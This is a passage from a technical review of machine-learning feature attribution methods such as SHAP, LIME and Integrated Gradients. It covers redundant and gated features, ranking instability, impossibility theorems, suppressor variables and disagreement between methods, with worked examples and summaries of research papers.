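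The same problem arose with trained models. Oh fitted random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to functions with known logic, then tried to use x₁'s separate effect and its interaction with x₂ to identify how x₁ acted. This method never distinguished redundant from gated cases, and was right about 50% of the time overall. Labels based on the four inputs were right in 86% to 88% of cases, including about three-quarters of the redundant and gated ones.

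On real data, Oh examined random forests that predicted medical insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle rentals, and compared pairs of SHAP values that had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels, depending on the dataset. When both values belonged to the same feature in different predictions, 36% of pairs still had different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it was standalone for one and amplified for the other. These percentages cover only 812 of the 3,360 scores, because Oh excluded inactive features and uncertain labels.

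In the insurance model, smoking alone raised the predicted charge by about $18,800 on average among the smokers examined. Context added about $7,200 to this effect for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 for the others. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and left everything else unchanged. The results correlated at 0.96 with the in-context effects.

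The full set of Shapley values does contain much of this information. In the OR and AND example, x₁ scores 1/8 both times, but x₂ scores 1/8 in OR and −3/8 in AND. Oh trained a classifier to distinguish redundant from gated features in the real datasets. It was right 59% of the time with only a feature's own SHAP value, and 66% when it was also given how that value split into a separate effect and interactions. Adding the sum of the other features' SHAP values raised the accuracy to 96%. Applying Oh's rules directly to a set of Shapley interaction values worked about as well as running the four inputs.

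The labels depend on the threshold below which the user ignores an effect. Labels for trained models matched those for the true functions about 95% of the time when the threshold was a tenth of the output's standard deviation, but only 60% to 70% when it was a hundredth. Each label describes a feature's relation to all the others together, so it doesn't identify which of them is blocking or replacing that feature. Oh did not test whether the labels help people make decisions.

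### Redundant patches in images

An earlier paper, *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022), tested how attribution methods treat redundancy in images. The researchers started with an image of random noise and a trained network. They kept the network fixed and adjusted the pixels in two patches until either patch alone produced the same score for a class as both together. The patches then acted like the two inputs of an OR function, so the researchers expected a good method to credit both equally.

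The correlation between the two patches' scores over many such images was highest for guided backpropagation, at 0.70, followed by the plain gradient at 0.31. Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT both had correlations of about 0.2. Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, had a correlation of −0.68. It usually selected only one patch, because one is enough to preserve the prediction.

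A method can credit both patches just because it credits everything, so Khakzar and colleagues created other images in which one patch had no effect on the class being explained. Guided backpropagation gave that patch a lot of credit, and the SHAP version gave it about as much as it gave the patch that mattered. The researchers warn that such methods may not be dividing credit fairly in the redundancy test either.

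Neither test is as clear as the two-feature functions. In the correlation test, a method that always gave one patch twice as much credit as the other would still produce a perfect correlation. In the other test, the researchers ensured only that the patch as a whole had no effect. Its individual pixels could still have effects that cancelled out, and a gradient method would then be right to give them nonzero scores.

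### Correlated features and retrained models

These examples all use a fixed model, but another kind of tie appears with retraining. If two features, x₁ and x₂, are nearly copies of each other, one training run may produce a model that relies on x₁ and the next a model that relies on x₂. Both models may predict equally well, but accurate explanations of them will rank the two features in opposite orders.

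Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid this. They consider three properties:

- The ranking is faithful if it puts x₁ above x₂ whenever the model's score for x₁ is higher.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides between every pair of features. This differs from completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

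To prove this, suppose x₁ scores higher than x₂ in one possible model and lower in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say x₁. If the ranking is stable, it also puts x₁ first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model.

The theorem assumes only that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues derive this from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training procedure has no preference between them, then swapping them inside a trained model gives another model that is just as accurate and just as likely. Each feature therefore ranks first half the time, provided the two scores differ in almost every trained model, which they argue only informally. They checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

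The order of two features is arbitrary when they have equal effects on the outcome. Correlation alone is not enough, because if only one of two correlated features affects the outcome, a large dataset may lead every training run to the same ranking. When the effects are equal, correlation makes the differences between the scores larger, because a model that already uses one feature gains little from the other. The Lasso may keep one feature of a correlated pair and drop the other. For gradient-boosted trees, an idealised formula gives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two scores, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3, but the ratios in the researchers' experiments were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. In a random forest, whose trees don't build on one another, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

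In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They consider this an underestimate because the survey had little statistical power. The 68% refers to datasets, not feature pairs. An unstable pair can still have the same order in most models. In simulated data with groups of five correlated features, two models ranked a pair in opposite orders 16% to 19% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the order were random.

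The theorem is about a feature's importance over a whole dataset, such as the average size of its SHAP values. But the proof doesn't rely on any property of that average, so it also applies to one applicant's scores, as long as equally good models rank the features differently for that applicant.

Conditional replacement shares credit between correlated features, but according to Caraker and colleagues, it does not solve the problem when the features have equal causal effects. The linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ from the section on absent features shows why. With a correlation of 0.8 between x₂ and x₃, their conditional scores were 2.4 and 2.6, so x₃ still ranked first. If retraining swapped the two coefficients, x₂ would rank first. The scores tie only when the correlation is perfect, and then the ranking is no longer complete.

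Averaging over models does help. The researchers' method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and then averages these values over the models. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies and two training runs give the models 2x₁ and 2x₂. At (1,1) with a reference of zero, their scores are (2,0) and (0,2), and the average is (1,1). DASH gives tied scores to features with equal effects, and its scores are more stable but no longer satisfy completeness.

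With a limited number of models, the averages will rarely be exactly equal, so a user needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features by its standard error and report a tie if the result is between -1.96 and 1.96. But a result in that range may only mean that there are too few models. By their formula, it would take about 120 models to separate the perimeter and area of tumour cells in a breast cancer dataset.

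In the simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced disagreement about the order of a pair of features to between 3% and 4%. This shows that averaging removes much of the variation between training runs, but it isn't evidence that the method finds ties. If two features were interchangeable, two independent averages would still rank them in opposite orders half the time. The low figures suggest that the averages reflect small differences between the features in that dataset.

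### When is a tie the right answer?

Whether a tie is right depends on what the user wants to explain. If two features are interchangeable in a fixed model, they should tie because there is no reason to prefer either. The tie between x₁ and x₂ in x₁/2 + x₂x₃ gives the right amounts of credit, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know what would happen if one of them changed.

The right scores for correlated features depend on whether the question is about the model or the data, as does the choice between marginal and conditional replacement. If a doctor wants to know which of two nearly identical measurements matters more for a disease, the two should get equal scores, because the model's choice between them was an accident of training. A rejected loan applicant, however, is asking about the model that rejected them. If that model is 2x₁, the score of zero for x₂ is correct, and an average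 of (1,1) would wrongly suggest that the lender used x₂.

Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction. They stress that SHAP correctly describes each model, and they recommend reporting a deployed model's own scores when debugging it, with a warning that the scores are unstable. They also argue that correlation makes SHAP unreliable for checking whether a model discriminates through a stand-in for a protected attribute, because retraining can reverse the conclusion. In an audit of one deployed model, though, this instability need not be an error in the explanation, because one training run may have produced a model that uses the stand-in and another a model that does not.

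### Adding more numbers

Interaction indices are the most direct way to separate features that a single score cannot. They divide the prediction among features and groups of features instead of among features alone. With a reference of zero, they give:

| Function | Separate effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁/2 + x₂x₃ | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1 between x₂ and x₃ |

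Oh lists several versions, including SHAP interaction values, the Shapley–Taylor index, Faith-Shap and k-SII. They usually score groups only up to a chosen size, often two, so they have to assign larger interactions to smaller groups. In Oh's tests on trained models, k-SII was slightly better than the method based on four inputs at finding which pairs interacted. But as the −0.25 example shows, the user can't tell from a pair's interaction value whether one feature replaces the other or blocks it. The user also has more values to read, since 10 features form 45 pairs and 100 features form 4,950.

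Reporting necessity and sufficiency separately is simpler. With one reference input, it takes 2d + 2 model runs for d features and distinguishes AND, OR and the average. For classifiers, Chowdhury and colleagues define both scores as frequencies. Necessity is how often changing only the feature changes the predicted class. Sufficiency is how often inputs from the other class switch to the class being explained when they are given the feature's value.

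If all four combinations of two binary features are equally common, each feature of AND at (1,1) has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 1/3. For OR, each feature has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Sufficiency depends on the data. If x₂ were 1 in nine-tenths of the inputs, the sufficiency of x₁ in AND would rise to about 0.82, because x₁ would be the only feature equal to 0 in most inputs where the output is 0. Necessity and sufficiency still can't distinguish some features. For AND at (1,0), where the output is 0, x₁ is neither necessary nor sufficient for that output, so it gets the same two zeros as an unused feature, even though it affects the output when x₂ is 1.

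Chowdhury and colleagues used these scores to evaluate LIME and SHAP on models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They expected the highest-ranked feature to be both the most necessary and the most sufficient, but found that it sometimes was not. No ranking can meet this expectation for every model. In x₁/2 + x₂x₃, for example, x₁ is the most sufficient feature but the least necessary.

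Contextual Importance and Utility, or CIU, reports a different pair of numbers. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, vary one feature over its whole range while holding the others fixed, and record the lowest and highest outputs, Cmin and Cmax. If y is the actual output, then

importance = (Cmax − Cmin) / (highest possible output − lowest possible output)

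utility = (y − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin)

Importance measures how much the feature could change the output, and utility measures how favourable its current value is. In one example, the model's output can range from −0.217 to 1 and is currently 0.128. Varying x₁ moves the output between −0.217 and 0.664, so x₁ has an importance of 0.72 and a utility of 0.39. Varying x₂ moves it only between −0.091 and 0.128, so x₂ has an importance of 0.18, but its utility is 1 because no other value of x₂ would give a higher output.

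Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) can distinguish between features that get a score of zero for different reasons. Suppose a model computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, where both features range from 0 to 1, average 0.5 and currently equal 0.5. Both features have a Shapley value of zero relative to the average. CIU gives them importances of 0.9 and 0.1 and a utility of 0.5 each, so the user can see that x₁ matters a great deal but has a middling value.

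CIU does not solve the problem of redundancy. For OR at (1,1), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both get an importance of zero, as an unused feature would. CIU can also vary several features at once, which gives the two OR features a joint importance of 1, but the user has to know which features to group or try many combinations.

Främling and colleagues compared CIU with LIME and Shapley values on one prediction from each of three datasets, combining importance and utility into a single score to do so. CIU and Shapley values largely agreed on an iris flower and a house price, but not on the predicted survival of an eight-year-old boy on the *Titanic*. The researchers thought the Shapley value for his age was much too high, based on plots of the output against one feature at a time. Those plots show the same information that CIU uses. A Shapley value also counts the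 effect of age in combination with other features, so the disagreement does not show that the Shapley value was wrong.

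## What may a user conclude from a score?

A positive score does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output, even for a linear model. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 2 points for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant owes $1,000 and the average applicant owes $3,000, so debt gets a score of −2 × (1 − 3) = 4. The score is positive because the applicant owes less than average, but borrowing more would lower the output.

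For a linear model, the user can recover the effect of a one-unit increase in a feature by dividing its score by its distance from the reference. A score of 4 for a feature with value 1 and reference value 3 gives 4 / (1 − 3) = −2. For a nonlinear model, the same division gives an average rate of change between the reference and the input, which can differ in size and sign from the slope at the input.

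### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such predictions can fail badly. They consider a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to δ. Their theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

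The theorem also assumes that the reference or background data include values of the feature more than δ away from the current one. Finally, the class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour the user might test for within δ of the current value with linear pieces outside that range. Neural networks built from max(0, z) easily meet this condition.

The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave differently near the input. Take a single feature with a value of 1, a reference of 0 and δ = 0.1. By completeness, the score is f(1) − f(0), so it doesn't depend on whether the output rises or falls around 1. In these models, straight lines connect the listed points:

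| Output near 1 | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| falls | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rises | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

When the method uses background data, adjusting the slope of an outer piece changes the average output and can therefore give the score the desired value. With several features, the model is a sum of one such function per feature, so the failure can occur without interactions.

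Suppose a user has a rule for judging from the scores whether the output rises or falls. For a particular set of scores, the rule gives "rises" with probability p. A model whose output rises and one whose output falls can both have those scores, so the rule is right with probability p for the first and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no more than 1/2, and no rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss for every model in the class.

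The theorem limits what users can infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but both of these methods meet the theorem's two requirements, completeness and linearity.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. Suppose a model has the form ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the background values are 0.8 and −0.8 in equal numbers. At x = 1, a complete score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. For a family of such models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least 25% if the background data average zero.

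They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied features by up to 10% of their range. They tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise to feature values did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, all the methods were about as good as guessing.

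The theorem covers Shapley values with marginal replacement and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional replacement but leave it to future work. The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete. But the proof uses only models that are sums of separate functions of each feature. For those models, occlusion and unpenalised LIME with masks give the same scores as Shapley values with the same reference, so the same construction applies to them too.

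### How far can a user trust a slope?

The plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes, but how small they must be depends on the model. The function x + 0.001·sin(5000x) has a slope of 6 at x = 0, yet its output never differs from x by more than 0.001. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 therefore raises the output by about 0.1, whereas multiplying the slope by the change in x gives 0.6.

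Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs at other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one input is uninformative. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows limits on its size and on how fast it changes. For example, if a feature's slope is 2 and changes by at most 4 per unit, raising the feature by 0.1 raises the output by 0.18 to 0.22.

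They similarly prove that Shapley values with marginal replacement are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can therefore assign any outputs to almost any finite set of other inputs without changing the scores. Being informative is still a weak guarantee, because an explanation only has to rule out one pattern.

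For smooth models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods that are complete and linear, give unused features a score of zero, and produce scores that change only slightly when the model changes slightly. The model's curvature limits how much these scores can differ from the slope times the distance from the reference. If the model is nearly linear, a user can therefore treat it much like the lender's model.

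A user can test a feature more directly by changing it and running the model again. Suppose the output cannot change by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 changes the output by 0.01. If it does, the output must differ from its current value over at least a fifth of that range, so 11 queries at random points in the range will detect a change with a probability above 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test on ten pixels would take about 20,000 queries.

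### Does a zero score mean that a feature does not matter?

A feature can matter even if its score is zero for every input in a dataset, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

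Suppose a model computes f(x) = x₁(1 − 4x₂²), and the inputs (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) are equally common in the data. With marginal replacement, x₁ has a Shapley value of zero for all four inputs, yet changing (1,0) to (−1,0) changes the output from 1 to −1. The value at (1,0) is zero because two effects cancel. Adding x₁ after x₂ raises the average output by 1, but adding it first lowers the average by 1, because the replacement values for x₂ create inputs such as (1,1), where the output is −3.

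Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores. The shuffled data can include (1,1), where x₁ scores −2. They prove that if a feature scores zero for every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations. They also show that if a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled data is small, even when computed with KernelSHAP, the feature has little effect on the predictions for that data.

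### Does a higher score mean a more decisive feature?

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example in which the feature that settles the prediction scores zero. Each of the model's two features is 0 or 1:

f(1,0) = f(1,1) = 1, f(0,1) = 3/2, f(0,0) = −1/2

At the input (1,1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₂. In the logical sense from the section on Shapley values, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the expected outputs are:

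| Features known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Learning x₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning x₂ raises the expected output by 1/2 if it comes first and has no effect if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model in which x₁ = 1 guarantees the output but x₁ has a score of 0, so the problem is not limited to features with two values.

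They propose a different value function:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For numerical outputs, the user can allow a small tolerance. In the example, v is 1 for {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} and 0 for the other coalitions, so the corrected scores are (1, 0). With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the original scores measure something different, namely how much each feature contributes to the gap between the output of 1 and the average of 3/4. Someone who knew only that x₂ = 1 would expect an output of 5/4, so x₂ does affect the comparison with the average. The scores of 0 and 1/4 add up to the gap, as completeness requires. The score for x₁ is 0 because its two opposite effects cancel, not because it had no effect.

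The disagreement is partly about the word "influence". *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* cites earlier claims that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a score of zero. This is true of a feature that never changes the model's output, but not of x₂, which has no effect at this input but affects the output when x₁ = 0.

The corrected scores also do not show how much a feature changes the output or in which direction. If f(0,1) were 100 instead of 3/2, the corrected scores would still be (1, 0). The ordinary Shapley values would be about −36.9 and 12.6, showing that x₁ = 1 keeps the output far below average. The corrected scores suit a user who wants to know which features guaranteed a decision, while the ordinary values suit one who wants to account for a difference in output.

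For complex models, checking whether a set of features guarantees the prediction can be impractical. Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, can instead check a sample of inputs, but a guarantee that holds in the sample may fail for other inputs. They compared the top features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers but 0 for handwritten digits. Such differences show how much the top features depend on what the scores measure, but they are not evidence that either set of scores is wrong.

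### Is a feature with a high score linked to the outcome?

Doctors and scientists may want to learn about a disease from a model that predicts it. For this purpose, a nonzero score should at least mean that the feature is statistically associated with the disease. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that popular methods fail this condition because of suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the outcome by itself, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature.

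In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a good model corrects for age. To put numbers on this, let y be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, in equal numbers. Let a be the effect of age on blood pressure, which is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3 whether or not the patient is ill. The model receives x₁ = y + a and x₂ = a. The best model is

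f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = y

which is always right. The best model using blood pressure alone would be right 62.5% of the time, and one using age alone would be right half the time.

An ill patient with a = 1 has the input (2,1) and a prediction of 1. With the average values (0,0) as the reference, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give (2, −1). Shapley values with conditional replacement give (1/2, 1/2), because one can tell whether the patient is ill only from both values together. All of these methods therefore give age a nonzero score, although it has no association with the disease.

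*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a similar problem with normally distributed noise. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. In some cases the suppressor's weight in the model was more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the features with the highest scores would not reliably exclude it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same failure in simulations but cautions that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate.

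The scores describe the model correctly. Changing the age entry alone would change the output, and without age the model would make many more mistakes. But a doctor who knew that age was unrelated to the disease might reject this perfect model because age had a high score. An auditor might conclude that the model's predictions favour one age group, although the predictions have no statistical relation to age.

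A user can find associations by measuring the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which Haufe and colleagues call the pattern approach. In the example, the covariance is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age. But like DFAX, this approach measures each feature separately, so it can miss features that matter only together.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep such combinations while excluding suppressors. Their main example is a blood glucose test taken after breakfast:

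glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. At a glucose reading of 129, the probability of diabetes is 15% for a patient who ate 60 grams of carbohydrates for breakfast, but below 0.01% for one who ate 110 grams, because the larger breakfast is enough to explain the reading. Conventional Shapley values therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, and a reader could conclude that eating one protects against the disease.

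The association appears because breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and the calculation compares patients with the same glucose level. This is called collider bias. Martin and Haufe's method treats the other features as if someone had set their values. A glucose level that someone has set carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrates score zero. The user must know which variables cause which, and the scores describe the outcome itself, not a particular model's predictions.

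Even when a feature is truly associated with an outcome, changing the feature may not change the outcome. In the blood pressure example, the disease raises blood pressure. A drug that lowered the patient's reading from 2 to 0 would change the model's prediction from 1 to −1, but it would not cure the disease. Similarly, a change that raises an applicant's credit score may not make them more likely to repay a loan. Causal Shapley values account for effects between features, but they still explain the model's output rather than the real-world outcome.

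### What each score does establish

With a reference of (0,0,0), the scores for x₂ in the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²x₃ at (1,1,1), support these statements:

| Method | Score of x₂ | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | For a small enough change in x₂ alone, the output changes by about twice as much. |
| Occlusion | 1 | Setting x₂ to 0 and leaving the other features unchanged lowers the output by 1. |
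| Shapley values | 1/2 | If the features switch from 0 to 1 in a random order, switching x₂ raises the output by 1/2 on average. |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | If all the features rise from 0 to 1 at the same pace, the movement of x₂ contributes 2/3 of a unit to the output's rise of 3. |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 1/2 | If each feature is present or absent at random, the output is 1/2 higher on average when x₂ is present. |

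Each of these scores is zero for a feature that the model never uses, apart from sampling error in LIME and estimated Shapley values. So if a score differs from zero by more than that error, the model's output depends on the feature for at least some inputs.

Shapley values with conditional replacement measure how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction on average. They can be nonzero for a feature the model does not use, so a user cannot conclude from a nonzero value that the model uses the feature.

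## How much do the methods disagree on real models, and can tests say which is right?

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get conflicting results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens and asked practitioners how they handle it. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen explanations conflict.

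Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers directly, because LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a total. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures of agreement:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that both explanations include |
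| Rank agreement | share of the top k that both put in the same position |
| Sign agreement | share of the top k that both include with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | share of the top k with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both put in the same order |

One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on tables, news articles and photographs. One table was COMPAS, which records seven features of 4,937 defendants and whether a risk-assessment program rated them likely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the feature rankings from 10 of the 15 pairs of methods were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a loan dataset with 20 features.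 On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

Some of these measures need to be compared with chance. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the methods' top five of seven features. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so high feature agreement there is weak evidence that the methods agree. Rank agreement is much stricter, since random rankings would match in only 14% of positions.

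On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image regions. This is expected, because both fit the same kind of regression to the same regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient×Input in 7%. A third of their reasons were about the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition can mislead, because a faithful explanation of a biased model may look wrong. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two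 suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were.

### Conflicting answers or different questions?

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. The investor's slopes (1.05 and 10) rank the two investments in the opposite order from the contributions ($105,000 and $10,000), so the rank correlation is −1. For the applicant who owes less than average, debt has a slope of −2 but a score of 4, so the signs also disagree.

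The plain gradient disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients even on logistic regression, a simple model for which both methods are easy to compute accurately. On that model, the gradient ranks features by their weights, while Integrated Gradients ranks them by weight times distance from the reference. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with a model's complexity because complex models are harder to approximate, but difficulty of approximation doesn't explain the disagreement on logistic regression.

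Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and sorted the methods for neural networks by what they measure:

| What the score measures | Methods |
|---|---|
| sensitivity to small changes | plain gradient, SmoothGrad |
| contribution relative to a reference built into the method | Gradient×Input, LRP |
| contribution relative to a reference the user chooses | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
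| contribution relative to the average prediction | expected gradients, DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over many references) |

Researchers trained networks on simulated data in which each feature had a known, separate effect, then correlated each method's scores with those effects across 1,000 test examples. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the methods that use many references did consistently well when the reference was each feature's average. The plain gradient did little better than guessing on continuous features. For a linear effect, its score is about the same for every example, even when the feature's contribution varies.

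The gradient did much better at separating the ten features that mattered from ten that did not. It was almost perfect for linear effects, because an unused feature has a slope near zero. A contribution, however, can also be near zero for an important feature if its value is close to the reference.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different references cause most of the disagreement. But their simulations had no interactions or correlated features, and without interactions, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give identical scores for the same reference. The experiment therefore shows how much disagreement references can cause, but not how much interactions add on real data.

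### Putting age into bins

Preparing the data differently can also change an explanation. Patel trained a random forest to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then kept the forest unchanged. Patel grouped ages into three, five or ten bins, either equally wide or holding about equal numbers of people, and gave the forest the midpoint of each person's bin instead of their age. Patel then used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions in each of these six conditions and with the original ages.

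Patel also measured each method's random variation between runs, or noise, by rerunning it on the original ages. The table divides the median change that binning caused in the age score by the method's own noise:

| Bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
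| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's age score changed by more than its noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so only in the two with three bins. A ratio below 1 means that someone comparing two separate runs could not tell binning's effect on LIME from noise. It doesn't mean that binning had no effect, because Patel used the same random samples with and without bins.

The feature rankings barely changed. In every condition, the median rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. But a user who quotes the size of the age score could still report a different number.

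The forest's accuracy hardly changed either, and at most 5.8% of people received a different predicted class. But between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bins, kept their class while their KernelSHAP age score changed by an amount that noise alone would rarely produce. Many of these changes were tiny. The median change was about two percentage points of predicted probability with three wide bins and about a tenth of a point with ten bins.

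Binning also changes the input that the forest receives, so Patel does not call this a pure effect of the explanation method. With three equally wide bins, every age under about 41 becomes 29.2. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to its output for each year of age, and the average age is 39 both before and after binning. A 40-year-old's age score is 0.01 × (40 − 39) = 0.01 before binning and 0.01 × (29.2 − 39) = −0.098 after it. The score and the prediction both fall by 0.108, so the new score correctly describes the effect of the binned age.

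For KernelSHAP this equivalence is exact. The method builds its altered inputs by mixing the person's values with values from background data, and binning the ages before or after the mixing gives the same result. Explaining the forest with binning built in is therefore the same as explaining the original forest after binning the person's age and the ages in the background data. Patel tested this on 12 people and found a difference of exactly zero.

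LIME has no such equivalence. Patel had turned off LIME's quartile bins, so LIME drew samples around the original age and fitted a line to the forest's responses. A line fitted across several bins smooths out the steps between them. In the example above, its slope would stay close to 0.01 per year, and the fall in the prediction could appear in the surrogate's intercept instead. LIME's greater noise may also have hidden a real effect. Patel's experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and it covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model.

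### What each test of faithfulness favours

Stable scores need not be right, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. The randomisation tests described with the gradient methods check only whether scores depend on the model. Tests of faithfulness go further and compare the scores with the model's behaviour, but Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have defined faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. Each test gives some methods an advantage:

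| Test | Scores it favours |
|---|---|
| Do the scores sum to the gap? | complete methods |
| Deletion, with zeros as replacements | contributions relative to zero |
| Deletion, with added noise | slopes |
| Retraining after removal | scores that also credit copies of a feature |
| Infidelity, with small changes | slopes |
| Infidelity, with whole features removed | Shapley values and similar contributions |
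| Models with known answers | methods that share the designer's idea of absence |

The sum test is the easiest to pass. In Patel's experiment, the sum of KernelSHAP's scores matched the gap to about 16 decimal places, but the method's regression forces them to match.

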